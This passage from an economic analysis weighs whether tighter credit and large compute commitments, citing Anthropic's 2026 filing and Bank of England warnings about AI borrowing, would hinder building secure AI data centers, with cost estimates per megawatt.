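The assumption that a company able to fund $44 billion could also fund $46.7 billion was safer when investors were eager to fund AI. In late 2026, whether it holds depends more on the company. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) describes Anthropic's November 2 securities filing, which showed quarterly revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic also had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

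If secure construction raised those commitments by 6 percent, Anthropic would owe another $54 billion, more than nine months of revenue at the current rate. This figure overstates the cost, because Anthropic wouldn't need to secure every machine it uses, and not all of the commitments are for building new clusters. But a small percentage of a very large commitment can still be hard to finance.

Credit conditions are also a concern for the wider industry. Reuters reports in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system.

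Higher interest rates alone wouldn't make much difference. If investors' required return rose from 7 to 10 percent, the yearly cost of a $2.7 billion premium over 12 years would rise from about $340 million to $400 million, a small increase for a cluster that costs $9 billion a year.

A limit on borrowing could matter much more, especially for developers. At the debt levels Van Nieuwerburgh considers common, a developer puts $2.8 million to $4.2 million per megawatt of its own money into an ordinary facility. If lenders refused to finance any of the $2.7 million per megawatt premium for a secure one, the developer's contribution would rise by 64 to 96 percent. Lenders might finance some of the premium if a tenant agreed to pay higher rent for the secure building.

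Tighter financing could also make secure construction easier in some ways. If demand for AI computing fell, each month of delay would cost less, and builders and equipment suppliers would have more time for unusual projects. Companies might have fewer new clusters to secure. But they would also have less money for securing them, and a company trying to save cash would probably cut security features its customers hadn't asked for.

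Scarce credit can't explain why companies didn't build secure facilities in 2024 and 2025, when capital was easier to get. It could become the binding constraint for weaker companies and leased sites. For companies that can still pay for clusters from their own profits, the value of time and the lack of a commercial reward remain better explanations than scarce credit.
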